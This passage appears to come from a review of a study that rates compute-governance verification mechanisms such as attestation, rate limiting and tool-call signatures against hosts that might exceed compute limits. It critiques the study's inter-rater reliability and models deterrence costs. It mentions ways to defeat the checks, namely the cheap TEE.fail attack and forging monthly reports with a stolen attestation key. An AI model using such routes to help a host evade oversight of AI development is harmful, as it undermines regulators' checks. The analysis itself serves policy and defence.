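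That argument for rate limiting doesn't apply to a state that runs models for its own use, so the rating is probably too generous for a legal compute quota. Rating attestation as adequate against a medium-capability deployer also looks too generous, because the TEE.fail attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment. That rating would be more reasonable for a deployer that rents its machines and has no physical access to them.

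The ratings have little independent support. Ansari assigned all the adversary ratings himself, and nobody rated them again. A second rater repeated seven of the twenty separate ratings of how ready each mechanism is for use, and agreed exactly on five. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 when small disagreements counted less than large ones and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Changing a single rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13. In one of the two disagreements, the second rater gave a lower readiness rating to signatures on tool calls, which Ansari considers the most robust mechanism.

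Some adversary ratings are also hard to reconcile. Attestation is rated partial against a low-capability deployer but adequate against a medium-capability one, and the rating for counting usage on each call rises from inadequate to partial. A more capable adversary should not be easier to stop, so an independent second rating might well have changed these entries.

The zero in the bottom row is more credible than the individual ratings, because it follows from the state's ability to avoid commercial platforms altogether. But it covers only the twenty mechanisms, which don't include chip inventories, physical inspections or staff interviews. A treaty could use all three against this kind of host.

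### When raising the cost is enough

A check that a determined host could defeat may still be worth having if cheating becomes too expensive or too risky. If *G* is the gain from exceeding a limit, *C* the cost of evading the checks, *p* the chance of exposure and *L* the loss after exposure, cheating pays only if

*G* > *C* + *p* × *L*.

At an illustrative price of $2 each, the 200,000 extra chip-hours are worth $400,000 a month. With a 5% chance of exposure and a $10 million penalty, the expected loss is $500,000, so a company that cares only about money would keep to the limit. In this example, almost all the deterrence comes from the chance of exposure and the penalty, because the equipment for breaking attestation costs only $1,000.

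A scheme is more likely to be exposed if it needs many accomplices or has to defeat several separate checks. If a host has to defeat three independent checks and each has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 49%. But if all three rely on the same attestation key, the host can defeat them together by stealing that key, and the chance of exposure falls to 20%.

The argument that cheating costs too much fails when a host can cheat many times after paying once. With a stolen attestation key, for example, a host can file false reports every month until someone discovers the theft and revokes the key. The argument also fails when very few people need to know about the cheating.

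Penalties can also fail. A state that expects a decisive military advantage may accept any fine, and other states may be unable to impose one. A penalty also comes too late if a forbidden training run has already finished, so some party has to be able to stop the run before it finishes.

A weak check can make matters worse if a regulator relaxes other checks because of it. For example, a host that can forge attestation reports would benefit if the regulator accepted them instead of visiting the data center.
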